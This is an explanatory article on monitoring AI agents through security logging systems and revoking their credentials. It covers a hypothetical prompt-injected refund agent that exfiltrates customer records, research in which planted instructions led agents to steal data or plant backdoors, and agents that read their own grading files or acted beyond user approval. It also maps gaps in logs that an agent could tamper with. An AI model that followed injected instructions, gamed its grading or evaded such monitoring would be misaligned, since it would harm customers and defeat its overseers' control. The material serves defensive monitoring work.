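# Monitoring AI agents through SIEM systems and revoking their access when they behave abnormally

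## Security monitoring, AI agents and their credentials

Many organisations now run AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on other systems. Agents answer customers, handle purchasing and write code, using credentials much like an employee's to access mailboxes, databases and payment systems. Security teams monitor them with the tools they already use for people and servers. They collect activity records in a central system, search the records for abnormal behaviour, and revoke an agent's access when they find it. But these tools are older than the agents, and their builders designed them for human users and predictable programs.

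### How a security team watches its systems

A security operations centre (SOC) does this work. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, defines a SOC as a team, mainly of cybersecurity specialists, that works to prevent, detect, analyse, respond to and report on security incidents. The practitioner's essay *Security Operations Centers* uses this definition. MITRE's textbook on running a SOC is *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center*, by Knerler, Parker and Zimmerman.

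A SOC's main tool is its security information and event management (SIEM) platform. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as a platform that collects, combines and analyses log data from across a network for security purposes. Logs are the records that programs and devices keep of their own activity. An analyst can query the SIEM to find out what an account did last Tuesday instead of logging in to each machine separately. The SIEM also runs scheduled queries and raises an alert when the records match a rule, such as three failed logins from one computer within a minute, or depart from a baseline, a statistical description of normal activity. A poorly tuned SIEM may miss real incidents, or produce so many false alarms that tired analysts respond late or overlook the real ones. The Directorate considers excessive false alarms the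 more common problem because security teams tend to collect too much data.

Administrators first kept logs to find faults. SIEM grew out of two kinds of product that vendors sold as attacks and legal record-keeping requirements multiplied. Security information management stored logs long term and reported on them, while security event management monitored events in real time and linked related ones. Gartner analysts Mark Nicolett and Amrit Williams introduced the combined name in 2005. By 2021, SIEM services ranged from log storage and compliance checks to active countermeasures, according to *Toward the Integration of Cyber and Physical Security Monitoring Systems*. González-Granadillo, González-Zarzosa and Diaz (2021) found in *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM)* that the systems were slowly converging with big-data analytics.

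A separate system or an add-on to the SIEM, known as security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), now often handles the countermeasures. A SOAR platform runs a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps, when a particular kind of alert arrives. It might quarantine a computer, block network traffic or revoke a credential. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR can misclassify ordinary behaviour as an incident and interrupt services, and it advises most organisations to get their SIEM working well before they automate any responses.

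### What an agent is made of

A chatbot produces text for a person to read. An agent acts, and South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, makes this the dividing line: an agent takes action on decisions that the model reaches while it is running. Ordinary business software acts too, but a programmer can read its code and list every call it might make. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out that no such list exists for an agent, since the model picks the action at the moment of use and composes the details as well. (Both work for Aurite AI, a company that builds controls for agents.)

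The model in an agent only produces text. A program called the harness passes the model its inputs and executes its requests. The harness first sends the model a task and a description of the available tools, which are outside functions such as reading a record or sending a message. The model replies with a tool call, a request to use one of these tools with particular parameters. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again to get its next response. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) chart the same loop in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and note that it may repeat many times before the agent returns an answer.

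The harness handles each tool call in this loop, so it can record the calls for monitoring. The loop also creates a weakness, because whatever a tool fetches, such as a web page or a customer's message, enters the same input as the operator's instructions. The model may mistake fetched text for an instruction. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to tools and data sources. An MCP server might sit between an agent and a ticket system, giving the agent files to read and functions to call. The protocol's first design had no authentication, and its developers added it after users complained. In October 2025, South wrote that the protocol still had no standard way for an MCP server to identify itself to the system behind it, so developers improvised. A database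 behind such a server may log the server's account but not the agent whose request started the query.

Some agents also create sub-agents and hand them parts of a task, so a SOC may have to monitor several programs to follow one piece of work.

### How an agent gets access

Before an agent can act on another system, it has to prove its identity (authentication), and the system has to check what it may do (authorisation). How an organisation arranges this determines whose name appears in the logs and who else loses access when the SOC cuts the agent off.

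| Form of access | Name in the service's log | Who loses access after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | The agent | The agent |
| Delegated user token | The user, with the agent acting for them | The agent, for that user's data |
| Borrowed user login or token | The user alone | The agent, and possibly the user |
| Shared service account | The account | Every program on the account |
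| API key (a fixed secret string) | The key, if anything | Everyone who holds the key |

Government guidance favours the first arrangement. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells developers to give each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. But NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments on the concept paper, says that people commonly share their own logins with agents and that long-lived API keys are often the fastest way to get a trial running. An API key does not prove who is using it and usually gives access to everything the service offers. Keys also turn up unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone with access can copy them.

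Agents hinder investigations most when they use an employee's login. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that the records of every downstream system then look the same whether the employee or the agent acted. South recommends delegation instead, in which the user grants the agent a limited share of their rights and the agent stays identifiable as a separate party.

Delegation normally uses OAuth, the standard MCP also relies on for authorisation. An authorisation server issues an access token, which lets its holder call a service for a limited time. Because a long task can outlast that token, the server may also issue a longer-lived refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens. Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, including someone who has stolen them.

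No settled standard yet covers both monitoring AI agents and revoking their access. Booth and colleagues ask the public basic open questions, including how to revoke an agent's keys and how to make its logs tamper-proof. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has a summary of the replies but no practice guide, and still lists the project as soliciting comments.

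### A refund agent goes wrong

The running example is a refund agent at an imaginary retailer, and all the figures are invented. The agent reads support tickets, looks up the related orders and issues small refunds. It looks up about 40 orders an hour, with a standard deviation of 8, so most hours fall between 32 and 48. It sends mail through a sub-agent and queues batch refunds for later processing. It holds a 60-minute access token and a refresh token.

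A ticket arrives with hidden instructions in its text, and the agent follows them. It starts reading 20 customer records a minute and emailing them out through the sub-agent. At that pace, it sends 1,200 records outside the company before a single access token expires.

Very little here looks like a break-in. No login fails, because the agent's token is genuine, and no malware appears on any machine. The retailer approved both the tool that reads records and the tool that sends mail. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on agents describes a similar case, in which an attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's wide permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. Specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Because a trusted identity carried out every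 step, the audit logs look legitimate and detection takes longer.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported in August on an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get its own user what they had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. A search for intruders would have missed the fault, which could be detected only from the action itself.

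SOCs have faced part of this problem before, with human attackers who avoid malware and use the legitimate tools they find on a system, a technique known as living off the land. The Australian Signals Directorate says such activity is hard to identify and often succeeds. It advises recording how users and applications normally behave and looking for deviations.

### The comparison with a malicious insider

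The closest precedent is the employee who abuses legitimate access. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, Sharad argues that a security team can check who acted and whether they were authorised, but still not know whether the action should have been expected. He concludes that the methods for catching insiders (collect evidence, describe normal behaviour, flag departures) will suffice for agents, and that the hard part is getting good records of what agents do. Sharad writes for Splunk, which sells a SIEM, and his post advertises training sessions and gives no detection rates. His point about expected behaviour still holds, because of his three tests (identity, authorisation and expected behaviour), only the last would raise an alarm in the refund agent's case.

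The parallel is weaker on speed. An analyst who opens the alert 15 minutes after the theft began finds that 300 customer records have already been stolen. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them. Machine speed also makes baselines less reliable. Sharad expects a SOC that judges agents by human standards to get many false alarms, and one that treats them as ordinary automation to miss anomalies.

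Unlike an employee, an agent can also run as many copies at once, and Oswal and Cadeddu note that a copy may exist only for a single task. Suppose that thirty copies of the refund agent each read 40 customer records an hour. Together they take the same 1,200 records, but each copy reads at its usual pace for order look-ups. To see the theft, a SOC would have to add up their activity, which requires knowing that the thirty copies belong together.

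People's habits rarely change overnight or across a whole department at once, but an update to an AI agent's model, tools or other software can change the behaviour of every copy the same day. A baseline from the previous week may then no longer describe how the agent normally behaves. The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to keep earlier versions so that they can return to one whose behaviour they know to be good.

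A security team can question an employee about odd activity, and the Australian Signals Directorate says it should have the authority to do so. Questioning an agent is less useful to investigators because its answers are more output from the system under suspicion. The agencies' guidance on agents recommends checking agents' reports against system logs, with several independent monitors.

### From record to withdrawal

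A SIEM works on records of things that have already happened, so it cannot prevent the theft of the retailer's first record. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that an authorisation decision made after the effect is a report, not a control. Their system checks every action before it takes place. They acknowledge that each request must wait for the check, and that legitimate work stops when the checking service fails. Monitoring through a SIEM lets the agent work without waiting and aims to shorten the exposure window, the time from the first harmful action until the agent can do no more harm. The process has six stages.

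1. Record: the harness, the sub-agent and the retailer's order, customer and mail systems write down what they did.
2. Collect: the SIEM gathers these records and links the ones that belong to the same agent.
3. Detect: a fixed rule, or a comparison with the agent's baseline, picks out the bulk reading and raises an alert.
4. Decide: an analyst or a SOAR playbook judges whether the alert justifies a cut-off. If the agent was behaving properly after all, the result is a false revocation, and customers wait for their refunds while someone restores the service.
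5. Withdraw access: the SOC revokes the agent's credentials, which means making them invalid before they would have expired. Cancelling the access token alone may not be enough, since the refresh token can obtain another.
6. Check what remains: batch refunds still sit in the queue, and the sub-agent may hold credentials of its own and a backlog of mail to send. This residual work can carry on after the refund agent itself has lost all access.

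## What records an agent's activity leaves

While the refund agent steals customer records, six kinds of system may each log part of the theft: the model provider's servers, the harness, the gateway in front of the tools, the identity provider that issues the tokens, the business services the agent uses, and the operating system of the machine it runs on. These logs differ in value as evidence because an agent can tamper with some and has no access to others.

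### The model provider

Most organisations rent their model from an outside company, so the agent sends that company a request on every turn of its loop. The provider can log each request's time, API key, model and amount of text. Business customers can often get an administrative audit log, which lists events such as the creation of a key, and some can export the text of the exchanges for compliance. The service and the contract determine what the provider keeps and for how long.

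If the provider's logs include the text, they can prove that the model received the ticket with the hidden instructions and replied with a request to read customer records. They cannot prove that the agent read the records, because the harness executes tool calls on the retailer's side. The agent normally cannot change the provider's logs, but they cover only that provider's models and omit the agent's use of models elsewhere.

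### The harness

The most detailed record can come from the harness, since every model input and tool call passes through it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, publishes the nearest thing to a common format, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. In this format, a trace records one whole task and a span records one timed step within it. Each span has named fields, which can be mandatory, mandatory only under a condition (usually that the program has the information), recommended, or opt-in, meaning they stay empty until someone switches them on.

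That document defines the spans for creating and invoking an agent, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a tool call. The rules below are as of April 2026.

| Span | What it records | Mandatory fields | Conditional or recommended fields | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_agent` | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service | Operation name, model provider | Agent ID, name and version; model requested | System instructions |
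| `invoke_agent` | A request to an agent to carry out a task | Operation name, model provider | Agent ID, name and version; conversation ID; model requested | System instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Operation name | Tool name, tool call ID | Arguments and result of the call |

For an ordinary refund, the trace would contain one `invoke_agent` span, and inside it a span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each order look-up. The agent ID identifies the agent, the conversation ID identifies the session, and the tool call ID identifies the individual request. To find everything that followed from one support ticket, an analyst would search on the conversation ID. The model-call and agent spans may also include the ID of the model's response, which could help an analyst find the same exchange in the provider's logs.

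Very little of this information is guaranteed to be present. A tool span is valid if it contains only the operation name, and the specification doesn't list an agent ID among a tool span's fields. To learn which agent read a customer's record, an analyst has to follow the trace from the tool span up to the enclosing `invoke_agent` span, which may also lack an agent ID.

These gaps exist partly because the format is mainly used for debugging. OpenTelemetry's tutorial *Inside the LLM Call* opens with the problem of working out whether the model, a slow tool or a series of retries made an agent take 45 seconds to answer a simple question. Solving that problem requires timings and model names, but not firm proof of identity. Engineers also often keep only a sample of traces to save space, and the conventions list the fields that matter for choosing the sample. A sample is enough to find slow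 steps, but a SOC investigating a theft needs the specific trace that recorded it, which sampling may have discarded.

By default, the spans contain no conversation text either. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, messages and model output unless the operator opts in, because they are sensitive and often large. An operator who wants the text can put it in the spans, or store it separately and keep only a reference in the span. Greptime, which sells a database for this kind of data, points out in *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) that anyone with access to the traces can see text in the spans. Text stored separately can have its own access rules and deletion dates. With the default settings, the refund agent's trace could show 20 calls a minute to the customer look-up tool, but not which customers the agent looked up or the instructions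 hidden in the ticket.

The conventions are also unfinished. The April documents label them "Development", and a later notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, points to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository still had the Development label and no official release on 21 August. Changes to field names can make searches miss records. Version 1.37, for example, renamed the field for the model provider, but under the project's rules, tools built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing the old format unless an operator switches them over. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same fact under different names.

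Even complete spans are records that the agent software produces about itself. The application supplies the agent's name in a span, and the format does not verify it. If the agent can run commands on the machine that holds the harness, it may also be able to change the harness's settings or edit its log files before anyone collects them.

### Hooks on developers' laptops

That risk is greatest with coding agents, which often run on an employee's own computer and can execute almost any command. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company, which sells a SIEM, recorded such agents across its workforce. It had given hundreds of developers the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, and then realised that it had no record of what the agent did.

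Cursor has hooks, which are points in the agent's loop where Cursor runs an outside program and passes it a description of the current event. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines and attached it to the hooks for shell commands, MCP calls, file reads and edits, and the start and end of sessions and sub-agents. For each event, the script adds a line to a file on the laptop with the user, computer, session, model, tool, and command or file path. Log-collecting software already on Elastic's machines then forwards the file to the central store.

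At some hooks, Cursor waits for the script to allow or deny the action. Elastic chose to observe rather than block, so its script returns "allow" before it records anything. If the script crashes, Cursor goes ahead anyway. Elastic accepted this because an agent rollout that slows developers down "gets uninstalled", but it means that when the script breaks, the agent keeps working without a record.

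Elastic first had trouble getting data from Cursor. Cursor splits the script's file path at any space, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never ran and produced no error. Cursor also reads its hook settings only at startup, so no data arrived until users restarted it, even though the deployment tool had reported success on every machine. Analysts also found the first log format very hard to search because it kept each event's details in Cursor's nested structure, which differed between event types. Elastic then copied the most useful fields to the top level of every line and kept the original structure beneath them.

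In the two months after the May 2026 rollout, the script logged over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the team.

A log like this is also a detailed record of how individual people work. Elastic leaves out file contents, prompts and model responses, and gives only the small team that runs the system access to the fields. Before the rollout it told staff what it would collect, who could search it and why, and it reports no objection to the principle. The omissions make investigations harder, since the log shows what the agent did but not what it had read or why it acted. Full command lines can also be sensitive, because people sometimes type passwords into them.

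Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script, and that on a Mac the log file is writable by its owner until the collector sends it. The agent runs under the owner's account, so an agent following an attacker's instructions could also edit the file. To detect tampering, Elastic looks for machines that stay active but stop sending events. This would catch an agent that switched off logging, but not one that deleted a single line. On machines where Elastic distributes the script through its company Cursor account, developers can also avoid it by logging in to Cursor with a personal account.

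### The tool gateway

An organisation can also record tool calls outside the harness by routing them through a gateway or MCP proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The gateway can log which credential the agent used, which tool it requested, what it sent and what came back. If the gateway runs on a separate machine and the agent has no administrative access to it, the agent cannot alter the log. An entry proves that the request reached the gateway and, if it includes the tool's answer, that the tool responded.

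When a database behind an MCP server has recorded only the server's account, the gateway's log can supply the agent's name, but the agent's records still have to be linked to the server's. Greptime describes how an agent and an MCP server each produce their own trace, with nothing to connect them. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for MCP, which date from version 1.39, the agent's side sends the trace's identifier with the request, so the server's span appears inside the agent's. In Greptime's example, a support agent asks for an order, and one trace contains the model's decision to call the tool, the request as it left the agent, the same request as the MCP server handled it, and the model's final reply. Both programs have to support the conventions. If the server ignores the identifier, the analyst has to match the two traces by timestamp.

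A gateway doesn't record activity that bypasses it, such as shell commands on the agent's own machine or direct calls to a service with an API key. Elastic's data suggest that it could miss a lot. Before the hooks, the company's list of MCP servers in use included only those that people remembered to mention. Afterwards, Elastic found more than 300, 86% of which had only one or two users each. A company that set up a gateway only for the servers it knew about would have missed many of these.

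### The identity provider and the services

The identity provider records which account or program asked for a token, when, and with what permissions. The agent cannot rewrite these entries unless it has administrative rights on the provider. The entries show that the provider issued a credential, but not what the holder did with it or, with a bearer token, who the holder was. The provider would log one entry when the refund agent obtained its access token and another when it renewed the token about an hour later. All 1,200 records could be stolen between those two entries, and both would look routine.

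The best proof that an action took effect comes from the service that carried it out. The customer database can record which account read which customer's details, and the mail system can record the sender, the recipient and the time. Again, the agent can change these logs only if someone has given it administrative rights over the service. The logs contain nothing about the agent's task or the ticket that started it, though. They may also omit reads, which many services don't log by default because reads are so much more numerous than changes. Half of the refund agent's theft consists of reads, so the customer database will have no record of that half unless someone has switched on read logging.

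### The operating system kernel

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. These requests are known as system calls. Software that logs them can therefore record what a program did without relying on the program's own logs.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that runs an agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network connections of the agent and every program it starts. One example shows why a harness log may not be enough. An agent follows instructions for checking citations, to which an attacker has added a step that runs a script. The harness log shows one command, which finished successfully, but the system calls show that the script opened the user's private keys and connected to an outside server. In another case,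 a single action in the harness log involved 35 connections to a bibliographic database.

To test whether the recordings captured behaviour consistently, the team ran each of 77 tasks three times with each of three models, all in one harness. In 92.2% of comparisons, a set of runs of the same task was more alike than a set that included runs of a different task. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test of the final result. In 16 of these, the agent had also done something unrelated to the task, which those tests did not detect. Most often it had contacted a service it had no reason to use, and in six cases it had read the files for grading its own work.

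Bühler and colleagues planted five kinds of attack in the instruction files that agents use: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each task five times with the planted instruction and five times without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 planted runs, and fixed rules applied to the system calls flagged 14 of those. All four missed attacks were backdoors, which changed a setting inside the folder where the agent had permission to work. The rules raised no alert in the 32 runs where the agent carried out no attack, but that sample is too small to exclude a false-alarm rate as high as 9%.

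The researchers found no significant slowdown from the monitoring, but with ten runs for each condition and run times that varied widely on their own, the test could detect only large effects. They also used a single harness, in a laboratory, with attacks from a published test set.

Commercial products use similar methods. *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, a product announcement in Help Net Security, reports about seven processes at the kernel level for every action an agent writes in its log. The figure comes from Sysdig, the vendor, and the announcement gives no method or sample. One ordinary command often starts several processes, so the figure doesn't mean that six out of seven actions are hidden. It is consistent with AgentSpy's finding that an agent's log is much coarser than the activity beneath it.

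An agent without administrator rights on its machine normally cannot alter the kernel's records if the monitoring software sends them elsewhere. With those rights, it could turn the monitoring off. The retailer has a larger problem, because the refund agent does its damage on other systems. The kernel records from the agent's machine would show encrypted connections to the customer database and the mail service, much as they do on any working day, but no customer names. Kernel records are therefore better suited to coding agents, which work with local files and programs, than to agents that mostly call business services. If a vendor hosts the agent, the customer usually has no access to the kernel.

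### Whose action was it?

When an agent works with an employee's login or token, its activity can be mistaken for the employee's, even on the employee's own laptop. Elastic notes that ordinary endpoint security tools cannot distinguish a coding agent's commands from the developer's, because both run under the developer's account in programs that the developer started. Elastic's hooks make the distinction possible on that machine because each log line includes both the user and the agent, but they do not change what other systems record. For example, if the agent uses the developer's token to copy source code from a company server, the server's log still shows only the developer.

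An analyst can try to match the two logs by time and by the file or record involved. That may work when the developer was asleep, but it works much less well when the developer and the agent were working in the same project at the same minute. Because the server's log cannot show which of them acted, an employee may be suspected of something an agent did, and an employee who did take data can blame the agent.

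Delegated tokens help only where the service records both the user's name and the agent's. Shared service accounts are worse than borrowed logins because they may not even narrow the search to one person. Even if agents have their own identity, thirty copies of the refund agent may share one agent ID. Telling their work apart then requires the conversation ID, which few business services record.

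### The model's stated reasons

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they request a tool, and some harnesses keep it. This text can connect an input to an action, which service and kernel logs cannot. If the refund agent's model had written that the ticket contained an instruction to email the customer file to a certain address, an analyst could go straight to the ticket. Even Bühler and colleagues, who built their tool to avoid relying on the agent's account, consulted that account when the purpose of a run was unclear. In the citation task, it helped them see that the agent had checked publication titles when it had been instructed to check identifiers.

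An agent's logged reasoning is as weak a form of evidence as its answers to an investigator. A model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice, or leave out the real one. Hidden instructions that change what an agent does can also change how it explains itself. A harmless explanation therefore does not clear the agent. Hostile text in the log can also mislead a second model used to read the reasoning.

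The text of a model's reasoning is often unavailable. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return it in encrypted form. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry's conventions include a count of how much reasoning a model produced, but the count doesn't reveal the content. Where the text is available, it is most useful as a lead to check against other records. Sysdig's technology chief, Loris Degioanni, goes further in the Help Net Security announcement, treating any mismatch between an agent's report and its actions as a detection in itself. His company sells tools for finding such mismatches, but a real one does deserve an analyst's attention.

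### The refund agent's theft in the logs

The customer database and the mail system can prove that someone read the records and that messages left the company, which are the most important facts. Only text from the harness or the model provider can link those facts to the ticket.

| Step | Where it would appear | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket with hidden instructions arrives | Ticket system; harness or provider logs, if they keep text | Any sign in the default harness record, which has no message text |
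| The model asks for customer records | Harness; provider's logs, if they keep text | The customers' names, unless someone has switched on the recording of arguments |
| The agent reads 20 records a minute | Customer database, gateway, harness | The database entries, if read logging is off |
| The sub-agent emails the records out | Mail system, gateway, the sub-agent's own spans | The link to the refund agent, if the sub-agent starts a separate trace |
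| The agent renews its access token | Identity provider | Everything the agent did with the token |
| Batch refunds wait in the queue | Order system or job queue | The agent's name, if the queue runs jobs under its own account |

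## Getting the records into the SIEM

Separate systems log the refund agent's reads, emails and token renewals, and each system uses its own field names. A chain of programs carries these records to the SIEM and puts them into a form an analyst can search with one query. Records can go missing or lose their meaning at any point in that chain.

### The path of one record

For each of the 1,200 look-ups, the harness calls the customer look-up tool and writes a span when the tool responds. The harness sends spans in batches. By default, OpenTelemetry's standard batch exporter waits up to five seconds between batches and discards new spans once 2,048 are waiting.

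A five-second delay matters little here, but some spans arrive much later because a program exports a span only when the step it describes has ended. The harness therefore exports the `invoke_agent` span for an hour-long task only after the hour is over. If only that span contains the agent's ID, the SIEM receives the look-ups as they happen but cannot attribute them to an agent until the theft is finished. Developers can prevent this by having the harness copy the agent ID onto every tool span.

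The span then reaches a collector, a program that receives records from many sources, cleans them and forwards them. The collector must first remove secrets, because every later system stores whatever it receives. It must delete passwords and access tokens entirely, since anyone who could search the SIEM could use a live bearer token. It can keep the token's ID, which identifies the token but gives no access.

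Personal data is harder to handle. When an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined, the system that Oswal and Cadeddu built stores the parameter names but never their values. Its table has no column for values, because nobody has yet decided which ones are safe to keep. Under such a rule, the refund agent would leave 1,200 entries with a `customer_id` parameter, and an analyst could not tell whether it had read 1,200 customers' records or one customer's record 1,200 times. A keyed hash preserves this difference, because the collector uses a secret key to replace each customer number with a scrambled value that is always the same for that customer. If the hash had no key, anyone could recover the customer numbers by hashing every possible number and comparing the results.

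The collector next converts the record to a common format and adds the agent's owner and permissions from the company's inventory. It should add them immediately, because the permissions may have changed by the time an analyst looks them up a month later. Finally, it sends the record over an encrypted connection to the SIEM, which adds it to a searchable index. A record that doesn't fit the expected format may end up in an error table that no detection rule searches.

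### Delay, loss, duplication and sampling

If the collector crashes, it loses any records queued in memory but keeps those queued on disk. The lost records make the agent look inactive to the SOC, unless the SOC checks for active machines that stop sending, as Elastic does.

Duplicates appear when the SIEM stores a batch but its acknowledgement gets lost, so the collector sends the batch again. An ordinary hour of 40 order look-ups then appears as 80, which is five standard deviations above the agent's average. The SIEM can drop the second copy if every event has a unique ID. The program that logs the event has to assign the ID, because two genuine reads of the same customer's record can otherwise look identical.

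Records also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a rule runs every five minutes and searches records of events from the previous five minutes. The customer database's entry for 14:03 arrives within seconds, but the gateway's arrives at 14:10. The rule misses the gateway's entry because the 14:05 search runs before it arrives, and every later search starts after 14:03. Searching by arrival time, or over longer, overlapping windows, solves the problem. Inaccurate clocks cause smaller ordering errors. If the database's clock is three seconds behind, the query seems to come before the tool call that caused it.

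Sampling does the most damage. The whole theft followed from one ticket, so its records may all be in one trace. If they are, engineers who keep one trace in ten at random have a 90% chance of discarding them all. Some teams instead wait until each trace is complete and keep it if it contains errors or slow steps. That would probably discard the records too, because no call failed or was slow. Security events therefore need a separate route that branches off before any sampling.

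### Four formats for agent events

The best-established common format is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open-source project that AWS and Splunk announced in August 2022, according to VentureBeat's *OCSF explained*. It sorts events into numbered classes, such as class 6003, API Activity, which covers requests from one program to another. OCSF also has profiles, which are sets of extra fields that can be added to several classes.

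AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* reports that OCSF 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. One part of the profile describes the model. The other, `message_context`, has fields for the session, the client program, the service, the AI's role and the number of language-model tokens (units of text, unrelated to access tokens). lmodel's published copy of the schema shows no field there for a tool's name or arguments, so these have to go into the general API fields. A guest article in VentureBeat suggests that a jump in token counts could reveal an unusually large hidden prompt, but the refund agent's ticket needed only a few lines of hidden text, which would hardly change the count.

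The object name "Agent" in lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)* can also mislead. It refers to a security sensor installed on a machine, so an AI agent has to be recorded elsewhere.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, puts the agent in the user field. Its *AOS tracing with OCSF*, part of the Agent Observability Standard, maps an agent's tool use to class 6003 and gives the user's type as "AI Agent". Most of the agent-specific detail goes into `unmapped`, OCSF's container for data with no standard place. OWASP's samples are inconsistent about where the tool's name goes. One gives the operation as `tools/call` and puts the tool's name under `unmapped`, while another uses the tool's name as the operation, so a rule written for the second would miss the first. Both samples read a customer table but have activity code 1, which means "create" in this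 class, so a rule that counts reads by their code, 2, would miss both.

Microsoft has a separate format for its SIEM, Sentinel, called the Agent Event schema. Version 0.1.0 has dedicated fields for the agent, the tool, the model, the session and the model's reasoning. It also distinguishes the agent that makes a request from the agent that receives it, which would suit the refund agent's hand-over to its mail sub-agent. But the agent's ID and name are only recommended, and the tool fields are optional. The event type is free text because Microsoft considers the range of agent actions too unsettled for a fixed list. Two products could therefore both comply with the schema but share few fields or values that an analyst could search on.

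*Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) proposed five categories of event: agent discovery, risk assessment, data access, policy enforcement and data lineage. The most distinctive is data lineage, which links separate accesses into one record, for example when an agent gathers customer data over three days and then shares a summary. A lineage event could also link the reads made by the thirty copies of the refund agent, each of which reads at a normal pace.

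Iqbal, who works for the security company Zscaler, tested the idea on 28 minutes of one firm's network traffic. The method identified all 57 of Cursor's connections among 525 sessions. This is weak evidence because the test covered only one application, which contacts servers with "cursor" in their names, and did not cover lineage across days. The text was an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months, and it expired in June 2026.

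| Format | Status | The agent | The tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSF with AI profile | Version 1.8.0, March 2026 | General user field | General API fields |
| OWASP's standard | Built on OCSF | User field, type "AI Agent" | API fields and `unmapped` |
| Sentinel Agent Event | Version 0.1.0 | Dedicated fields, recommended | Dedicated fields, optional |
| Iqbal's framework | Expired draft | `agent_id` | `tool_name` in a sample event |

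A SIEM can translate records when they arrive or when someone searches them, and Microsoft supports both. Translating at search time leaves the original record intact, so a corrected translation also applies to old data, but it can slow searches of large collections. Translating on arrival makes searches faster. A copy of the original is worth keeping either way, because these formats are unsettled and a later investigation may need a field that seems useless today.

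### The look-up before and after translation

This is a shortened version of the harness's record of one look-up. The retailer's developers added the ticket and access token IDs and copied in the agent and conversation IDs.

```json
{
  "trace_id": "4f1c",
  "span_id": "b7a9",
  "start": "2026-10-06T14:03:07.412Z",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
  "gen_ai.tool.name": "lookup_customer",
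  "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call-0193",
  "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {"customer_id": "20417"},
  "gen_ai.agent.id": "refund-agent",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "conv-771",
  "retailer.ticket_id": "T-88213",
  "retailer.token_id": "tok-5c1"
}
```

The collector turns it into this OCSF event, also shortened:

```json
{
  "class_uid": 6003,
  "activity_id": 2,
  "time": 1791295387412,
  "metadata": {
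    "version": "1.8.0",
    "profiles": ["ai_operation"],
    "uid": "b7a9",
    "correlation_uid": "4f1c"
  },
  "actor": {"user": {
    "uid": "refund-agent",
    "type_id": 99,
    "type": "AI Agent",
    "credential_uid": "tok-5c1"
  }},
  "api": {
    "operation": "lookup_customer",
    "request": {"uid": "call-0193"}
  },
  "message_context": {
    "uid": "conv-771",
    "ai_role_id": 4,
    "application": {"name": "refund-harness"}
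  },
  "enrichments": [{
    "name": "actor.user.uid",
    "value": "refund-agent",
    "data": {"owner": "payments team", "can_read": "all customers"}
  }],
  "unmapped": {"ticket_id": "T-88213", "customer_ref": "9e2f"}
}
```

Tenzir's *Message Context* lists role code 4 as an agent. The customer number is now a keyed hash, and the owner and permissions are new. From this one event, an analyst can use `ticket_id` to find the hidden instructions and `credential_uid` to find the identity provider's entry for the access token. The `credential_uid` also identifies the credential that the SOC would have to revoke.

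The database query needs more preparation. Some databases can already write OCSF events, but the `actor` field is empty in a sample MongoDB event for a refused command. Even a filled field might name only the MCP server's account. To address this, the MCP server could put the trace ID, here `4f1c`, in a comment inside each query. If the database logs query text, its entry will then contain the same ID as the harness's event, and the SIEM can match the two exactly instead of guessing from their times.

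### In the SIEM or before it

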